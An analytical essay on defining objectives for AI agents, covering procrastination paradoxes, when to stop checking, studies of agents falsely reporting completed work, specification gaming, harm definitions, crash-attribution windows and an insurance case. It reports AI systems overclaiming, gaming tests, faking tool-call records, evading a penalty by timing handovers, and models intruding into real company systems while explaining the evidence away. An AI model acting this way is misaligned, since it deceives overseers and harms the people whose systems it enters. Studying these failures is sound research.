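If φ is "0 = 1", the principle implies that T never proves a contradiction. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so the agent's confidence in its successor comes from a theory that can prove any statement, true or false.

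An agent that uses standard set theory avoids the paradox because it can't prove that its successor's proofs are reliable. It therefore can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. But the same limitation prevents it from approving obviously safe changes to its own program. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb, and warn that removing it may bring back the paradox.

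With a deadline at step 100, the agent at the last step has no successor, so it presses the button. Earlier versions of the agent can then safely leave the task to that one. This ends the infinite regress, but an agent that doesn't care when the button gets pressed may still wait until the last step. If the button has a 0.1% chance of jamming at each step, waiting from step 1 to step 100 succeeds only about 91% of the time. An agent that takes this risk into account would press at once even without a deadline, because waiting succeeds at most 99.9% of the time, so the paradox arises only if waiting has no downside.

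With discounting, pressing the button now is worth 1 and pressing it later is worth at most γ, so the agent presses it now however much it trusts its successor. Discounting also resolves a related puzzle, in which a button gives t points if the agent presses it after t steps. Without discounting, waiting one more step is always better, so the agent never presses it. With γ = 0.99, the best time to press it is after 99 or 100 steps, which are worth the same. But the discount then determines the agent's choice, and it makes anything in the distant future nearly worthless, which the designer may not believe.

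Fallenstein and Soares also use discounting to let an agent trust its successors safely. Discounting puts a known limit on the total reward after step T, and the limit shrinks as T grows, so comparing two plans reduces to a series of claims about finite stretches of time. An earlier result of Fallenstein's gives an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which can trust the next about claims of the form "for every number n, a certain checkable condition holds". "The AI does not destroy the world up to time n" is such a condition. If a claim of this form is false, a finite record can refute it. The claim that caused the paradox, "the button gets pressed at some time", doesn't have this form and no finite record can refute it, so the partial solution doesn't let the agent trust its successors about it.

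In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem. One objection is that real agents don't last forever and rarely act on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares answer that the informal argument needs only enough trust in one's successor, and that a system using probabilities instead of proofs ran into almost the same paradox. The difficulty therefore isn't limited to one logic, but this isn't evidence that trained agents procrastinate because of it. Similar procrastination can occur without any formal logic, as when each hospital shift leaves a job with no deadline to the next shift.

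### How many checks are enough

Nick Bostrom describes the opposite problem, in which an agent finishes its task but never stops working on it. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*, summarizes his example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once the agent seems to have made them, it always prefers becoming more certain that there are ten to doing nothing, because it may have miscounted or its memory may be false. It therefore keeps counting and may take over more and more resources to do so.

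Checking is valuable only if the agent can correct what it finds, because checking doesn't create paperclips. Suppose a completed task is worth 1 and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that something is wrong. Each check reduces that value by 0.0001 and finds half of any remaining faults, which the agent repairs with no further reduction.

| Check | Doubt afterwards | Gain from the check | Gain minus cost |
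|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.0050 | 0.0049 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 0.00125 | 0.00115 |
| 4 | 0.063% | 0.00063 | 0.00053 |
| 5 | 0.031% | 0.00031 | 0.00021 |
| 6 | 0.016% | 0.00016 | 0.00006 |
| 7 | 0.008% | 0.00008 | −0.00002 |

The agent should stop after six checks. In general, if the initial doubt is d and a check costs c, the nth check pays as long as

d / 2ⁿ > c

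If each check used a millionth of the resources, the number worth doing would rise only from 6 to 26. But if checks used no resources, each one would bring a small gain, so the agent would never stop.

A small loss per check is thus enough to stop the agent, but only if the objective includes it. If each check also takes up a nurse's time worth 0.001, the hospital wants the robot to stop after three checks. A robot whose objective includes only a loss of 0.0001 per check will do six. Bostrom's agent is an extreme case because its objective gives no value to anything it uses up in checking.

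Repeated checks may also share a fault. Suppose half of the initial doubt comes from the possibility that the agent's only sensor is broken. More readings from that sensor can't reduce this part of the doubt, so only five checks are now worth making. But a new kind of sensor that removed half of the remaining 0.5% would be worth 0.0025, or 25 times the value lost by making an ordinary check. The agent would then have a reason to build new equipment, which is closer to Bostrom's worry than endless counting is.

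Discounting prevents procrastination but doesn't by itself stop the robot from checking its work. With γ = 0.99, a repair that comes 100 steps late is still worth 37% of the original reward, so an unpenalized check that might lead to a repair is still worthwhile. A deadline works better, because if only medicines delivered by 17:00 count, nothing the robot does at 17:01 can help unless it doubts its clock. Further work also helps. A robot with ten more medicines to carry loses time on each check, even if the objective has no term for checking.

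### Agents that finish without noticing

Bostrom's agent can quantify its uncertainty, but language models that control robots often can't determine whether they have finished a task. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as turning on a lamp. Each model saw only what was in front of it, got no signal from the simulator about whether its actions had worked, and had to end each attempt with a report. Chen and colleagues scored whether the task was done and, separately, whether it was both done and correctly reported.

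| Model | Task done | Done and correctly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with reasoning | 30.7% | 26.4% |

Doubao and InternVL completed almost the same share of tasks, but InternVL often ran out of steps without reporting. For example, a model might turn on the lamp, then move away and keep looking for a way to finish. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 more often made false reports. Scoring only the final result would have hidden these differences, and scoring only correct reports would have ranked the version of Qwen that completed fewer tasks above the other. Telling models whether their actions had worked helped most of them complete more tasks but improved the reports of only some.

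Newer models with more information are better at judging whether they have completed a task. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), models write code to control a robot arm and can use camera images, contact feedback and the arm's state to judge whether they have succeeded. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 claimed success, they were right 88% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and setup. But Claude Sonnet 5 made no explicit claim in 70 of 75 attempts, nearly always because it reached a limit on time or tool calls. Its score therefore depends more on whether an attempt with no claim counts as a failure than on how accurate its claims are.

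### Agents that report work they haven't done

Software agents usually have a record of everything they have done, yet they often misreport it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files for tasks such as auditing a billing service's security or checking mathematical proofs before sign-off. All the files fitted within each model's memory limits. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

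Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The agent ended by explicitly claiming to have read everything in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%. The combined share of false claims and omissions ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

"Review" is open to interpretation, since a good reviewer might search for the important passages instead of reading every file. But an agent that says it read a file in full when it hasn't seen a line of it has made a false claim on every admissible reading. The 52.8% figure is therefore less open to dispute than the combined 80.4%, which includes agents that may have thought a selective search was enough. Smyth and colleagues also designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so the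 rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had seen every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew to look again. Requiring agents to delegate some of the reading to other agents increased the number of complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model.

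*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared customer-service agents' closing messages with the company's simulated database. An agent might tell a customer that it had refunded $686 when the database contained no refund. Such false claims ended 45% of failed runs in the airline tasks, 47% in the retail tasks and 3% in the telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system, which may have discouraged false claims, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

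These percentages leave out successful runs. Of all 9,876 runs, 616 (about 6%) ended in a false claim of success. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of such claims were false. The 7% figure is relevant to a customer who hears that a refund has gone through, while the percentages for failed runs are relevant to a developer who wants to know how agents behave when they fail. In a separate test, older models had to record "success" or "fail" in a database. Among the failures for which they recorded a status, 75.8% were marked "success".

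Asking another language model to read the conversation did little to catch the false claims. Advani measured how often a judge found a random false success more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no combination of five judges and five sets of instructions exceeded 0.65. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tasks. The judges included GPT-4o and o3-mini, so current models may do better. Still, checking the database would be better than using a judge or the classifier.

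A chatbot can also claim to have done something it has no tools to do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested four open-weight models on requests such as setting a reminder. With no tools available, 8.7% of responses claimed an action that never happened, as in "Done! I've set a reminder", and another 37.2% promised something the model couldn't deliver. As in the procrastination paradox, an empty promise leaves the task to a later step, but here nothing will run at that step. The models could also decline, and did so openly in 41.2% of responses.

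### Why a false claim can pay

Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations for overclaiming that their experiment doesn't test. One is that training may have rewarded convincing reports because the grader couldn't tell them from real work. The other is that the training tasks may have been so easy that the models always did what they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The models would then behave differently only when the work became long or tedious.

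The first explanation is easy to express in numbers. Suppose an agent earns 1 for a claim of completion that the grader accepts, 0 for admitting that the task is unfinished, and −9 for a false claim that the grader catches. If the grader catches every false claim, the agent should claim success only when it is more than 90% sure, because

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0

But if the grader catches only one false claim in ten, a false claim earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average, the same as an honest admission. The agent then gains by claiming success whenever there is any chance that it has finished. To restore the 90% threshold, the penalty would have to rise from 9 to 99. Gathering better evidence is often more practical than imposing such a large penalty.

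Rewarding honest admissions should help too. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI reduced o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. But the GPT-5.6 models, which came later, still gave misleading accounts in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may have taught models to admit that a task is impossible without teaching them to admit skipping part of a possible one.

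A grader can compare the final report with the record of the agent's actions, provided the agent can't alter that record. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Some of the agents expected the scoring system to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with them.

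### Passing the test or satisfying the client

An automatic test replaces the agent's report with a condition that a program can check, but an agent can meet the condition without completing the task. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which this can happen. In one, a model has to complete several tasks from separate files, but one file is empty. The model knows that the test checks only whether every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed the test by inventing a summary of the missing article.

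In another setting, a programming problem comes with several tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. The model can decline to submit any code, but some models wrote code that passed every test, including the wrong one. This is less clearly cheating, because the instructions were to write a solution that passes the tests. The model did what it was asked if those instructions are read literally, but not if the task was to solve the problem and the tests were only evidence of a solution.

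Every frontier model tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited its instructions more often, by 32% to 170%. The increase was much larger in coding settings, possibly because many of the training tasks involved code. Some of the increase may also reflect greater ability, because the earlier models had trouble getting far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat.

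Training can make a test less informative without changing the test. Suppose 30% of an agent's attempts complete a task. A test passes 95% of these and 10% of the others, so about 80% of the attempts that pass are complete. If training then teaches the agent to pass the test on half of its incomplete attempts, only about 45% of the attempts that pass are complete. The designer would see the pass rate rise from 36% to 64%, although the agent completes no more tasks.

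Human acceptance can cover requirements that nobody thought to put in a test. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, and people judge whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. At its release in October 2025, the best agents succeeded on less than 3% of the projects, even though agents were improving quickly on automatically scored tests of computer use. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3% of them. The use of human judges can't fully explain the early gap, because the projects were also longer and more varied than most test tasks.

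A human judge is slower and more expensive than a program, and two judges may want different things. A confident report can also mislead people, as Smyth and colleagues note in discussing research on training from human feedback. A client who reads only the summary of a security audit is a less reliable judge than a program that checks which files the agent opened. The client can do better by examining the work itself, but must then decide how long to spend on it, and each further check finds fewer faults than the last.

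For the hospital robot, a pressure pad can detect whether a tray is on the desk, and a nurse can confirm that it holds the right medicine for the right patient. The hospital could give 4 points for the pad's signal and the remaining 6 for the nurse's confirmation. It would also need a rule for what happens if no nurse comes, or the task could remain unfinished indefinitely with the medicine on the desk. Acceptance clauses in contracts serve this purpose.

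## Harm as an event to be avoided

A nurse can confirm a delivery by looking at the tray, but looking at a patient who has died doesn't show whether the robot harmed her, because she may have been dying already. Most definitions of harm compare what happened with a baseline, such as the patient's earlier condition or what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. The labelling function L works from a single step, so it can't apply the label *harm* until somebody has chosen a baseline.

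Philosophers disagree about which comparison to use. Ben Bradley called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) quote him in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* and reply that autonomous systems need a formal definition because, unlike people, they have no informal understanding of harm.

### Losing something or being badly off

In *The Metaphysics of Harm* (2008), Matthew Hanser argued that to suffer harm is to undergo an event, namely losing a basic good or being prevented from receiving one, and that to harm somebody is to cause such an event. He rejected *state-based* accounts, on which to harm people is to put them in a bad state. One of his examples is a Nobel Prize winner who loses exceptional mental abilities and is left with ordinary ones. The loss is plainly a harm, though having ordinary abilities is hardly a bad state.

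The philosopher Unruh bases one case on an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson's 2011 reply to Hanser, in which a gene causes paraplegia. Someone who could never walk hasn't lost the ability, yet seems to have suffered a harm. Hanser can answer that the gene prevented this person from receiving a basic good, but it is hard to say when that event happened.

Thomson had earlier held that harm leaves people worse off than they were before, but Rabenberg notes in *Harm* that she rejected this view in her reply to Hanser. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* classes her reply as a causal account, on which an event harms people by causing them to be in a bad state. It classes two of Hanser's later papers the same way, so Thomson and Hanser may disagree more about what the victim suffers than about what harming is.

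Another objection to Hanser is that a loss is harmful only because of the state that follows it. Suppose two patients go blind at the same moment, and one can see again the next day. Their losses were alike when they occurred, so we have to consider how long the blindness lasted to explain why one was worse. An objective based on losses would penalize the robot once for each patient. One based on bad states would penalize it for every hour of blindness, which would also give it a reason to help the patients recover.

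### What would have happened otherwise

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. They compare the agent's action a with a default action ā, such as giving a placebo or following standard clinical practice. If a led to outcome y in circumstances x, the harm is

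h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

U is the person's utility, a number measuring how well things go for her. P is the probability that the default action would have led to outcome y*, given what actually happened. The maximum excludes outcomes that would have been worse for her than the actual one. A matching formula counts those cases as benefits.

Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, so a penalty for each death can't distinguish them.

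| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Expected benefit (would have died untreated, but survive) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm (would have survived untreated, but die) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0.3 | 0.3 |

According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, because treatment 2 kills people who would have lived. An agent can share this preference if its objective is

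V = U − λh

where λ is its *harm aversion*. With λ = 1, treatment 1 is worth 0.8 and treatment 2 is worth 0.7. The agent would then prefer even a harmless treatment that saved only 75% of patients to treatment 2.

Survival rates alone don't determine h, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without treatment. Calculating h requires a causal model of how the disease and the drug work, and a default action, which never counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues object to the use of a default, describing a doctor who prescribes a drug that causes a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. They think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, but h is 0 if prescribing the drug was the default. A score of 0 may be an advantage when training an agent, since penalizing bad luck doesn't help it choose better. A hospital that wants to record every injury would need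 another measure.

### Two threats to one patient

Suppose the robot gives a patient the wrong medicine at 14:00, which kills her at 14:05. At 14:06 the oxygen supply fails for an unrelated reason, and this would have killed her at 14:07. In Bradley's version, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs refugees by mistake just before rebels would have killed them all. Most people would say the drone harmed the refugees.

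On Hanser's account, the patient suffered a harm because she lost her life. Whether the robot harmed her depends on whether it caused that loss, and deciding that requires a theory of causation. If a cause is something without which the event would not have happened, the answer depends on whether dying at 14:07 would have been the same loss.

For Richens and colleagues' formula, let U be 1 if she is alive that evening and 0 if she is dead, and let the default action be giving the right medicine. She would have died anyway, so

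h = max{0, 0 − 0} = 0

If the oxygen had only a 90% chance of failing and nobody knows whether it would have failed, h is 0.1. A robot that loses 100h points would lose 10 points for killing her instead of 100, so it has less reason to be careful with patients who are already in danger. Richens and colleagues also give a more general formula that follows the effects of an action along chosen causal paths. A designer can get h = 1 by leaving out the path through the oxygen supply. Beckers and colleagues complain that this formula comes with no rule for choosing the paths.

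Their own definition begins with a causal model, a set of variables and equations showing how some variables depend on others. Let A be 1 if the robot gives the wrong medicine and F be 1 if the oxygen fails. S is 1 if the medicine kills the patient, K is 1 if the oxygen failure kills her, and D is 1 if she dies. The equations are

S = A

K = F and not S

D = S or K

In fact A, F, S and D are 1, while K is 0 because the patient was already dead when the oxygen failed. Changing A to 0 makes K equal to 1, so she still dies. Beckers and colleagues therefore use a more flexible test of causation. An action x *rather than* an alternative x′ causes one result rather than another if three conditions hold:

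- The action and the result both happened.
- Changing x to x′ would have produced the other result, perhaps with some other variables held at their actual values.
- The action as described contains no irrelevant parts.

Holding K at 0 and changing A to 0 gives D = 0, so the robot's action caused the death.

An action that causes outcome o is then a harm if two more conditions hold, where d is a *default utility*:

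U(o) < d

U(o) < U(o′) for some outcome o′ such that x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′

If the default utility d is the value of being alive, the robot harmed the patient. The default utility also distinguishes harming someone from failing to benefit them. Beckers and colleagues think a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

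| | What the designer must choose | Did the robot harm the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Hanser | Which goods are basic, and a theory of causation | Yes, if it caused her death |
| Richens and colleagues | Default action, utilities and causal model | No by the simple formula. Yes if the designer leaves out the oxygen path |
| Beckers and colleagues | Default utility, utilities and causal model | Yes |

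Beckers and colleagues' answer seems the best here, but their model reaches it by using separate variables for dying of the medicine and dying from lack of oxygen. A model with only A, F and D can't show that the robot caused the death. Whoever chooses the variables has therefore in effect already decided that these would be different deaths. Beckers and colleagues accept that such choices can be disputed, but argue that a formal model at least makes the dispute precise.

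The definitions also disagree about treatment 2, which kills 20% of patients. Richens and colleagues count it as harming only those who would otherwise have recovered, 10% of all patients. Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that it harms the full 20%, if survival is the default utility and dying of the drug and dying of the disease are separate variables.

### How late could the same death come?

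A patient will die on Monday without treatment. A doctor treats her, and she dies of the same disease a week later. Did the doctor cause her death?

The simplest test asks whether that death would have happened without the treatment. The answer depends on how much the death could have differed and still been the same event. In David Lewis's theory, an event is a class of regions from different possible worlds, so the precise question is whether the class that contains her actual death also contains a region in which she dies a week earlier. Philosophers call an event *fragile* if a small change in its time or manner would have made it a different event.

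Suppose deaths are fragile, so that a later death is a different death. A doctor whose treatment delays a patient's death from Monday then causes the later death, because it would not have happened without the treatment. An agent that must never cause a death would refuse to treat her. But if failing to act can also be a cause, as Beckers and colleagues allow, refusing causes the death on Monday, and every option breaks the rule. Fragility also makes trivial acts count as causes, such as a nurse opening a window and so bringing the death forward by a second.

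Now suppose a person's death counts as the same event whenever it happens. Then the doctor doesn't cause the patient's death, but neither does a robot whose mistake kills a patient a week early, because that patient was going to die anyway. Since everyone dies eventually, no killer ever causes a death under this rule, and an agent that follows it would be permitted to hasten any number of deaths.

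A compromise that treats deaths less than a day apart as the same and deaths further apart as different can't be a rule about identity. If Monday's possible death is the same as one 23 hours later, and that death is the same as one 23 hours after it, then the first and last must be the same, but the rule counts them as different because they are 46 hours apart. An agent could also exploit the rule by hastening a death by 23 hours seven times, if the hospital compared each action only with the situation just before it. Comparing the final time of death with one fixed forecast would prevent this.

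Another idea is to identify a death by its cause. The doctor's patient dies of the same disease, so the death is the same and the doctor didn't cause it, whereas a poisoning would be a different death. This handles both cases but allows an agent to hasten a death by worsening the patient's disease.

The hospital could instead penalize hastening a death but not delaying one. Identity is symmetric, so this difference has to come from the penalty rule and not from a rule about which deaths are the same. The hospital also has to choose the size of the penalty. If the robot loses 100 points for any hastening, it loses as many for opening the window as for poisoning someone. If it loses 1 point for each day of life lost, it loses about 0.04 points for poisoning someone with an hour to live.

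Richens and colleagues' formula gives the proportional version if utility measures days of life. With no treatment as the default, the doctor does no harm and provides a benefit of seven days, while a mistake that shortens a patient's life by seven days is a harm of seven. Nobody has to decide which deaths are the same event. But the robot in the oxygen case would have shortened its patient's life by only two minutes, so its penalty would be almost zero.

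Beckers and colleagues offer a way to treat such cases differently. In their main example, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, but much less badly than the collision would have. If we hold fixed that the collision didn't happen, then without the fence Bob would have been unhurt, so the car harmed him. But he would in fact have been worse off if the car had done nothing. An action is a *strict* harm only if, in addition,

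U(o) ≤ U(o″)

where o″ is the outcome that would really have followed from x′, with nothing held fixed. Steering into the fence instead of doing nothing fails this condition. Bob thinks he could have avoided both the car and the fence if the system had alerted him. If he is right, steering into the fence instead of alerting him was a strict harm, so the answer depends on which alternatives the model includes.

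If the default utility is a long life, applying this definition to the patients also distinguishes a doctor whose patient dies of the disease from one whose treatment eventually kills the patient.

| Rule | Treatment adds a week, then the disease kills her | Treatment adds a week, then its side effects kill her | Robot's mistake kills her a week early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cause a death (later death is different) | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
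| Never cause a death (always the same death) | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Count days of life lost | No harm | No harm | Harm of seven days |
| Beckers and colleagues | No harm | Harm, but not strict harm | Strict harm |

An agent that avoids only strict harm can give both treatments and still has a reason not to kill anybody early, even by two minutes. This rule is the best of these for such cases, but it depends on a causal model that lists the right threats and alternatives, and a hospital will rarely have such a model for every patient.

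### Thirty seconds or five

After a car crash, it is often impractical to work out what would have happened if the driver-assistance system had behaved differently. Regulators and manufacturers use a simpler rule, attributing the crash to the system if it was on shortly beforehand.

The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, requires companies to report certain crashes if the driving automation system was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the start of the crash and the end of the crash. A May 2026 Federal Register notice restates the 30-second limit. "Engaged" includes an attempt to switch the system on, even if the system rejected it.

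Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety statistics supporting an application for European approval, covers FSD (Supervised), a system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver watches. Tesla counts a collision as happening with the system engaged if it was active "at any point within five seconds leading up to" the collision. The company says it does this because drivers need time to recognize a hazard and take over, and because the system may switch itself off shortly before impact. Tesla already applied a five-second rule to Autopilot in 2020.

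| What happened before the crash | NHTSA | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| System switches itself off 3 seconds before | Engaged | Engaged |
| Driver tries to switch it on 3 seconds before, but it refuses | Engaged | Not engaged |
| Driver takes over 12 seconds before | Engaged | Not engaged |
| Driver takes over 40 seconds before | Not engaged | Not engaged |

The windows serve different purposes. NHTSA wants to find crashes that deserve investigation, so it can tolerate including many that the system had nothing to do with. Tesla uses its window to compare collision rates, where wrongly including a crash is as misleading as wrongly leaving one out. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 150 metres in five seconds and more than 900 in thirty. A driver who takes control thirty seconds before a crash has usually had time to make a new mistake.

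Tesla's figures for January to October 2025 show how much the choice could matter. On North American highways, the company counted 142 major collisions in 1,206 million miles with FSD, and 2,430 in 11,409 million miles of manual driving in Teslas with active safety features. The FSD rate is about 45% lower. To make the two rates equal, a 30-second window would have to move about 104 collisions from manual driving to FSD, raising the FSD count by 73%. The shorter window therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't control for weather, traffic density or time of day, which may matter more.

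The definition of a crash also affects the count. Tesla counts a collision only if it sets off an airbag or similar restraint, or changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A two-tonne car that hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by only about 2 km/h, so Tesla would not count the collision unless a restraint deployed. NHTSA, by contrast, requires a report within five days whenever a vehicle hits a pedestrian.

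NHTSA's order also covers contested cases. A vehicle is involved in a crash if it contributes to another vehicle's impact or if someone alleges that it did, and the company must report before verifying the facts. This rule is sensible for collecting reports, but a penalty based on it would punish a system for every false allegation.

A fixed window would also be risky in a training penalty. If a developer penalized only crashes that happened while the system was active or within five seconds afterward, the system could avoid the penalty by handing control to the driver six seconds before a crash it predicted. A longer window would make this harder because the system would have to predict the crash earlier, but it would also penalize the system for more of the driver's own mistakes. The developer could reduce the incentive by penalizing dangerous handovers separately.

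### A test exercise that was also an intrusion

An agent can cause harm while doing what it describes as harmless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests. In each test, the model's task was to retrieve hidden information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to enter. They stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

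On Davidson's view, retrieving the information for the exercise and breaking into a company could be two descriptions of one act, as when Cedric burned a scrap of paper that was also a valuable document. A scoring program that checks only for successful retrieval would reward the act without recording the intrusion. The designer would need a separate label for entering a real system, even though the test was supposed to make such entry impossible.

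How far the models could plead ignorance, as Cedric could, varied:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the test network.
- An internal research model investigated whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it realized its mistake, though it usually continued when Anthropic reran the situation.
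- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real.

Anthropic hasn't yet studied the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in the same depth.

In July, Anthropic had attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failures because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. In September it concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 record to make the evidence of a real environment clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

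This behaviour would undermine a harm penalty that depends on the agent's own estimate of the risk. Suppose completing the exercise is worth 10 points and breaking into a real system carries a penalty of 1,000. The agent should stop if it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the target is real. If it explains away the evidence until its estimate falls to 0.5%, the expected penalty is only 5 points, and it goes ahead. Increasing the penalty helps only if the agent doesn't respond by lowering its estimate further.

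The intrusions required both the misconfiguration and the models' actions, whereas either the medicine or the failed oxygen supply would have been enough on its own. On the counterfactual account, the misconfiguration and the models' actions each harmed the companies. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) lists the objection that the account makes us see many harms where there is only one. A designer can penalize the model in full and still accept that whoever set up the test was also responsible, but adding up the harm attributed to each would exaggerate what the companies suffered. Counting incidents also requires a choice. Anthropic treats four runs of Opus 4.7 against the same target as one incident, so its four incidents consist of seven runs.

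In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true, so the results may not predict what they would do to a real company.

A description that misleads the agent can also mislead whoever checks its work. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of individual actions without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. A harm detector may therefore do better if it judges what the agent did and what resulted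 before it reads the agent's explanation.

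## How contracts, insurers and prediction markets settle disputed events

Insurers, courts and prediction markets also have to decide whether, when and how many times an event happened, with large sums of money at stake. The people who write their rules have had far more practice at defining events than designers of reward functions, so disputes under those rules are good evidence of what a careful definition can achieve.

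### One occurrence or two

On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew two airliners into the twin towers of the World Trade Center, sixteen minutes apart, and both towers collapsed. In July, the developer Silverstein Properties had insured the complex for about $3.5 billion "per occurrence". The damage far exceeded that, so the insurers owed up to $3.5 billion if the attack was one occurrence and up to $7 billion if it was two. Derrington observes in *Occurrences* that the collapses didn't raise the count to four, since each continued the damage that an impact had begun.

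In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003, available on OpenJurist), the federal appeals court in New York compared the insurers' wordings. Only one of about two dozen insurers had issued a final policy before the attack. The others had issued *binders*, temporary contracts that provide cover while the parties settle the details, and had worked from different drafts.

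| Form | What counts as one occurrence | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|
| WilProp, from Silverstein's broker | All losses "attributable directly or indirectly to one cause or to one series of similar causes" | One |
| Travelers | No definition | Two |
| Industrial Risk Insurers | All loss "arising out of or caused by one event" | Two |
| Allianz | A loss or series of losses "arising out of one event" | Two |

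The court held that the WilProp wording allowed only one answer, because two crashes in a single coordinated plan were at the very least a "series of similar causes". This definition adds together the losses from related causes whether or not the crashes were one event, so it doesn't need an identity criterion for events.

Travelers had left "occurrence" undefined. The court considered a term ambiguous if a reasonably intelligent person who knew the whole agreement and the customs of the trade could give it more than one meaning. This test is close to asking whether the term has more than one admissible reading. The court added that a contract can be ambiguous for one set of facts and clear for another; nobody would have needed a definition of "occurrence" if only one plane had struck.

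Silverstein argued that New York law already defined each direct physical cause as a separate occurrence. In a 1959 case, a court had counted two accidents when two walls built by the same contractors collapsed 50 minutes apart in heavy rain. The 2003 court replied that the 1959 case concerned liability insurance, which pays for what the policyholder did wrong, so there was no reason to look past the faulty walls to the rain. Under property insurance, which covers outside dangers, the cause could be each impact or the whole attack, and the court left that choice to a jury.

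Two trials followed in 2004. According to Mondaq's *9/11* (2006), the first jury found that nine of twelve insurers, and all 20 syndicates from the Lloyd's market, had agreed to the WilProp form. The second jury decided that the attack was two occurrences for the remaining nine insurers. Bagli (2004) reported in the *New York Times* that these nine had provided $1.1 billion of the cover and now owed up to $2.2 billion. Silverstein could therefore collect at most about $4.65 billion. Claims Journal (2006) reports that the appeals court upheld both verdicts and saw no error in the difference, because the forms "were designed with different interests in mind".

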